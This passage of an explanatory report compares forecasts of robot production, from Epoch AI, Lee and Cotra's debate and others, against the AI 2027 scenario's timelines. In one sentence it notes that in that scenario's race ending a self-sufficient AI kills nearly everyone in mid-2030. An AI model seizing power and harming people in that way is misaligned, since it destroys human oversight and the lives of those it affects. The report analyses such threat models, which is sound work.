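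All these dates describe what is technically feasible. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters want one, with a pause across the industry and then an international agreement. They point to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". The year in its title therefore shouldn't be taken as a new estimate of how soon AI could build a robot economy.

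### Epoch AI's forecast with human managers

Epoch AI forecast how many robots the world could make through the end of 2030 if ordinary engineers and managers did the work. The forecast begins with a demand shock at the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs. It starts from production of 200,000 humanoids a year, which Epoch AI expects by then, assuming growth slows from its present pace.

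At wartime growth rates, production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's forecast is lower because it expects robot makers to spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for more gears, leaving only about two years of growth at full speed. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

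AI 2027's million robots a month is 12 million a year, which falls between Epoch AI's plausible and lucky ranges but comes two years sooner. The two figures don't count the same things, since AI 2027 includes every new kind of robot. Epoch AI also leaves out superintelligent direction and robots that build more robots, both of which the scenario depends on, so its forecast is a baseline that the scenario should exceed and can't refute the scenario. Epoch AI expects robots building robots to matter only after the first few waves of production.

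The table helps show how much superintelligence would have to add. For each of Epoch AI's figures, it gives the implied doubling time and the date when humanoids alone would reach 12 million a year, assuming output grows at a constant rate from 200,000 a year. The last two columns show how long the same growth would take if sped up by a factor of five, as in AI 2027, or by the factor of three that Alexander gave.

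| Humanoids a year by end of 2030 | Doubling time of output | 12 million a year reached | At five times the speed | At three times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 12.4 months | Early 2034 | 14.6 months | 24.4 months |
| 3 million | 9.2 months | Mid-2032 | 10.9 months | 18.1 months |
| 5 million | 7.8 months | Autumn 2031 | 9.2 months | 15.3 months |
| 10 million | 6.4 months | Early 2031 | 7.5 months | 12.6 months |
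| 15 million | 5.8 months | Late 2030 | 6.8 months | 11.4 months |

The race ending allows about twelve months from superintelligence. A fivefold speed-up is enough in every row but the first, even if all the robots are humanoids. A threefold speed-up is enough only in the last. If nothing starts until the zones open around mid-2028, six months remain, and even a fivefold speed-up falls slightly short in the best case. The slowdown ending's five months are too few throughout. (Growth would really start slowly and speed up, so most of the dates in the middle column are probably too late, especially in the upper rows.)

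The scenario's production rate is easier to reach if machines other than humanoids count. For four-legged robots, Epoch AI gives 2 to 5 million a year by the end of 2030 as clearly achievable and 8 to 15 million as a central estimate. Adding its plausible range for humanoids gives 13 to 25 million walking robots a year, which is above the scenario's rate without help from superintelligence. That total is slightly too high because both kinds of robot use the same scarce gears. Drone production would be many times the scenario's rate, at 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits.

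If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million in 2031, according to Epoch AI's report. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation speculative, and the result is several times higher than the forecast with a demand shock, which is a good reason not to extend the trend into the 2030s.

### Lee and Cotra on self-sufficient AI

The slowest timetable comes from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, in his Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR. They debated self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing if every human died. This is close to the closed robot economy that AI 2027 gives a one-year doubling time. In the scenario's race ending, the AI must be self-sufficient by mid-2030, when it kills nearly everyone.

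Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years.

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a fully capable humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots implies growth rates not far below those in AI 2027. If 1,000 such robots exist at the start, their number must double every 14 months to reach 100 million in 20 years, or every 6 months to reach a billion in 10 years. In a similar example from Cotra, factories make 1,000 robots in one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. At that rate, they would make 100 million a year after about 17 years, which is within Lee's range.

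Much of the dispute is about where the doubling starts. Lee would count doublings from a prototype that nobody has built yet. Cotra replied that companies already make humanoids by the thousand, and that these are of little use mainly because their "brains" are poor, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful almost immediately, and production would already be well under way. In AI 2027, AIs also design better robot bodies.

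Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. He mentioned the sense of touch in a human hand, and the gap between a prototype that needs repair after a few days and a human body that can work for decades. He also described Starship's delivery robots, which worked well on pavements when he visited. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why.

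If factories steadily made a million robots a month, the number of working robots would level off at a million times the number of months each one lasted. Robots that lasted ten years would build up to a workforce of 120 million. If an elbow motor wore out after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, and nobody repaired it, the same factories could keep only about 230,000 robots at work. Nearly all output would then go to replacements, and the robot economy could hardly double in a year.

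Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspected that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra expected companies to train AI on that work beforehand because it would be profitable, and thought a general enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer fits the AI 2027 scenario well once automation has been under way for some years, but less well if superintelligence arrives before robots have spent much time in chip plants.

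Lee was more open to an arrangement in which AI runs the economy and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work. He thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace humans cheaply, but it would need tens of millions of people, and he hoped they would refuse. In AI 2027, well-paid volunteers build the first robots in nearly this way. Lee's objections therefore count much more against the self-sufficient economy of 2030 than against the first million robots a month.

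### The forecasts side by side

The table lists these forecasts with Todd's car-plant estimate and the doubling times from Forethought and Binder. The doubling times for Epoch AI and Lee come from the calculations above.

| Forecast | Who manages | Start | Output or number of robots | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Superintelligence | December 2027; zones in 2028 | 1 million robots of all new kinds a month by end of 2028 | About a year for the robot economy, less with trade |
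| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Expert-level AI, then superintelligence | February 2028 | 1 million a month by mid-2028 (projected) | Not given |
| Epoch AI, clearly achievable | Humans | End of 2027 | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by end of 2030 | 9–12 months (output) |
| Epoch AI, plausible | Humans | End of 2027 | 5–10 million humanoids a year by end of 2030 | 6–8 months (output) |
| Epoch AI, unusually lucky | Humans | End of 2027 | Over 15 million humanoids a year by end of 2030 | Under 6 months (output) |
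| Todd | Not specified | Once robots can do human physical work | A billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under 5 years | Not given |
| Lee, in Asterisk | Humans (implied) | Once a fully capable prototype exists | 100 million to a billion robots after 10–20 years | 6–14 months (stock, from 1,000 robots) |
| Cotra, in Asterisk | AI | Not given | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not within 10 years | Not given |
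| Forethought | AI at the level of top human experts | Not given | Not given | About a year or less (stock) |
| Binder | Full automation without superintelligence | Not given | Not given | Well under two years (whole economy) |
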